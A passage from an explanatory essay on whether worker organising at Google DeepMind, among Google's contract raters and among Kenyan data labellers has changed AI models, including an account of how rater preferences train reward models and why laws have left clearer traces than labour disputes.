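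On 12 November 2026 the unions CWU and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. The ballot had not yet taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported the company's main legal argument, that a recognised union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies staff work on. If that argument succeeds, the staff could win the ballot and still have no formal say in how Google deploys a model.

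The right to refuse a project might also achieve less than its supporters hope. If five of a hundred engineers decline to work on a targeting system, their manager can give the work to the other 95. Refusal could delay the system only if the five had skills the others lacked. That may be more common at a leading AI laboratory than elsewhere, and Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing researchers. Those sources support the union, so they have a reason to emphasise its strength.

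Resignations similarly attract publicity and deprive developers of people who are hard to replace, but they also remove the employees most likely to object next time. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) mentions a wave of researchers who quit other jobs over fears that AI might turn against humanity. There is no public evidence that any such departure in 2026 led a developer to change a model, strengthen a safeguard or delay a release.

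### How a rater's choice can reach the weights

Contract workers have far less bargaining power than DeepMind's researchers, but their judgements can influence a model more directly. During post-training, a developer often shows a rater a prompt and two possible answers and asks which better follows a set of guidelines. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard method, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

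P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. The developer next has the chatbot write many new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A few thousand people's choices can in this way affect answers to millions of questions that no rater ever saw.

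Working conditions matter because a hurried rater makes different choices. Suppose answer A is accurate and answer B is fluent but contains an invented source. These invented figures show what the reward model would learn from three groups of raters:

| Raters | Share who choose the accurate answer | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Have time to check the source | 90% | 2.2 |
| Guess in 40% of cases and check in the rest | 74% | 1.0 |
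| Mostly go by how well the answer reads | 40% | −0.4 |

Random guessing weakens the lesson but doesn't reverse it, and the developer can compensate by collecting roughly three times as many ratings. The last group is a more serious problem because these raters consistently reward the invented source, so more ratings like theirs would only make the chatbot more likely to invent one.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a Guardian investigation of Google's raters, based on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One said her time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words. From December 2024, raters could no longer skip prompts on subjects they didn't understand, including health, though they could flag their lack of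 knowledge. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus. One worker said the more domineering person usually prevailed, which makes agreement between raters weak evidence that they were right.

Google denies that these ratings directly affect its models. It told the Guardian that they are one of many sources of data that help measure how well its systems work. If so, the ratings may affect which version of Gemini engineers release, but they aren't used to train it. Some workers said they also edited answers and entered information, which is harder to explain as measurement alone. Outsiders can't verify Google's claim without knowing how it uses the results. Nobody has published a comparison of models trained on hurried and unhurried ratings from this workforce.

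### Pay, guidelines and data

Google's raters have won higher pay. On 1 January 2023, pay for raters at RaterLabs, whose only known client was Google, rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 or $14.50, according to CODE-CWA's *Thousands of Alphabet Contract Workers Secure Historic Pay Raise*, a union statement. Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, reported another increase that February. The Alphabet Workers Union also announced that raters who had lost their jobs after speaking out were reinstated. Better-paid raters might stay longer and gain experience, which could improve their ratings, but neither Google nor the union has released figures on rating quality before and after the raises. Much of the raters' work was also on Google's search results rather than a chatbot.

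At GlobalLogic, a manager told raters in 2025 that pay and benefits were not appropriate subjects for workplace chat. A rater who complained to the parent company, Hitachi, lost his job the next working day, and union membership then tripled, according to The Nation (2025). A charge of retaliation was still open in December 2025, as the docket in the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) shows. (The NLRB is the US National Labor Relations Board.)

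The rating guidelines changed in this period, but not at the raters' request. Rachael Sawyer, a rater, said that from February 2025 a model could repeat a racial slur if the user had written it first, though it still couldn't introduce one. A guideline document from April 2025 similarly excused the repetition of violent or sexual material. Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed. If the ratings fed into training, a change like this could alter what Gemini writes even if raters worked as carefully as before. Guideline writers have much more control over a model's behaviour than raters do, and labour disputes have not given raters a role in writing the guidelines.

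In Kenya, workers for the contractor Sama labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used them to train a detector that could keep such material out of ChatGPT. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* revealed their pay. Sama replied that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage. Over a 160-hour month, that is about $1.30 to $2 an hour, which largely agrees with TIME's account. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, as BigDATAwire reported. OpenAI still released the chatbot that November, and there is no evidence that losing the contractor made ChatGPT's safeguards better or worse.

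Meta's Kenyan workers had a worse outcome. Some of them labelled video from the company's camera glasses to teach its AI to interpret what wearers see, and they described the work to journalists. Less than two months after the journalists' investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which made 1,108 people redundant in April 2026. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, while a labour organiser called the decision retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. The dispute changed who did the labelling, but it is unknown whether it changed the labels or the AI trained on them.

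WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey in which Kenyan data workers reported earning an average of roughly $200 a month. Only 57 people answered, at a time when many feared for their jobs, so the figure is a rough guide. One contractor, CloudFactory, has begun offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects, a change the report links to two years of campaigning by the Data Labelers Association. Longer contracts could help labellers learn a task properly, but nobody has measured an effect on the data.

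The best-known Kenyan lawsuits against Meta involve people who removed harmful posts from Facebook, not people who rated chatbot answers. They are relevant to AI work because Meta argued that the moderators were employed by its contractor, Sama. A Kenyan judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they used its software, according to Nothias, a scholar at New York University. Higher judges allowed the cases to proceed in 2024, but in February 2026 the labour court postponed another ruling, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In April 2026 the American labour board also looked past the contractor. The NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026) treated Google as a joint employer of a contractor's staff, who were not AI raters either, and told it to bargain. Google said it would appeal, according to Smith's *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint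 Employer Ruling* (2026). If raters won the same status, they could negotiate with the company that sets their guidelines instead of a contractor that passes them on.

### Why law has left clearer traces

Labour disputes have produced much less evidence of technical change than laws have, partly because of what workers demanded. Raising raters' pay to $15 an hour, for example, doesn't require any change to a chatbot. China's standard and the EU's marking rule, by contrast, both specify properties of a system's output, as did actors' demand that Sora stop generating their likenesses.

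Developers can also escape pressure from workers more easily than they can escape laws. Meta could end its contract with Sama, but a company that wants European customers has to follow European law. When workers at one developer protest, its competitors can still take the work, as happened with Maven, whereas a law can bind them all. The Hollywood contracts of 2023 avoided this problem because each union bargained with the major studios jointly, so no studio had to accept the restrictions alone. AI developers have no comparable joint agreement with their staff.

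Workers' leverage often depends on law. Google opened its British offices to recruiters from another union, Prospect, in November 2026 after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). The DeepMind ballot and the Kenyan and American cases also rely on rights that legislators created.

Supporters of labour action can reply that this comparison favours documented effects, such as laws, and may miss projects that managers never proposed because they expected a staff revolt. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that staff leverage had never been very direct, and consisted of making controversial projects too costly to continue. Steinhorn also reports that DeepMind intends to loosen clauses that bar researchers from ever criticising it, after a former employee made the clauses public. Looser clauses could let outsiders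 learn about unsafe practices sooner, but they wouldn't change a model by themselves.

The Maven protest probably kept Google out of more military work than the one contract its staff had opposed. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its new principles. Microsoft, which had made no such promise, stayed in and won. Google's managers also learned from the protest how to prevent another one. A former employee who left over Maven told Fortune that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise in 2026.
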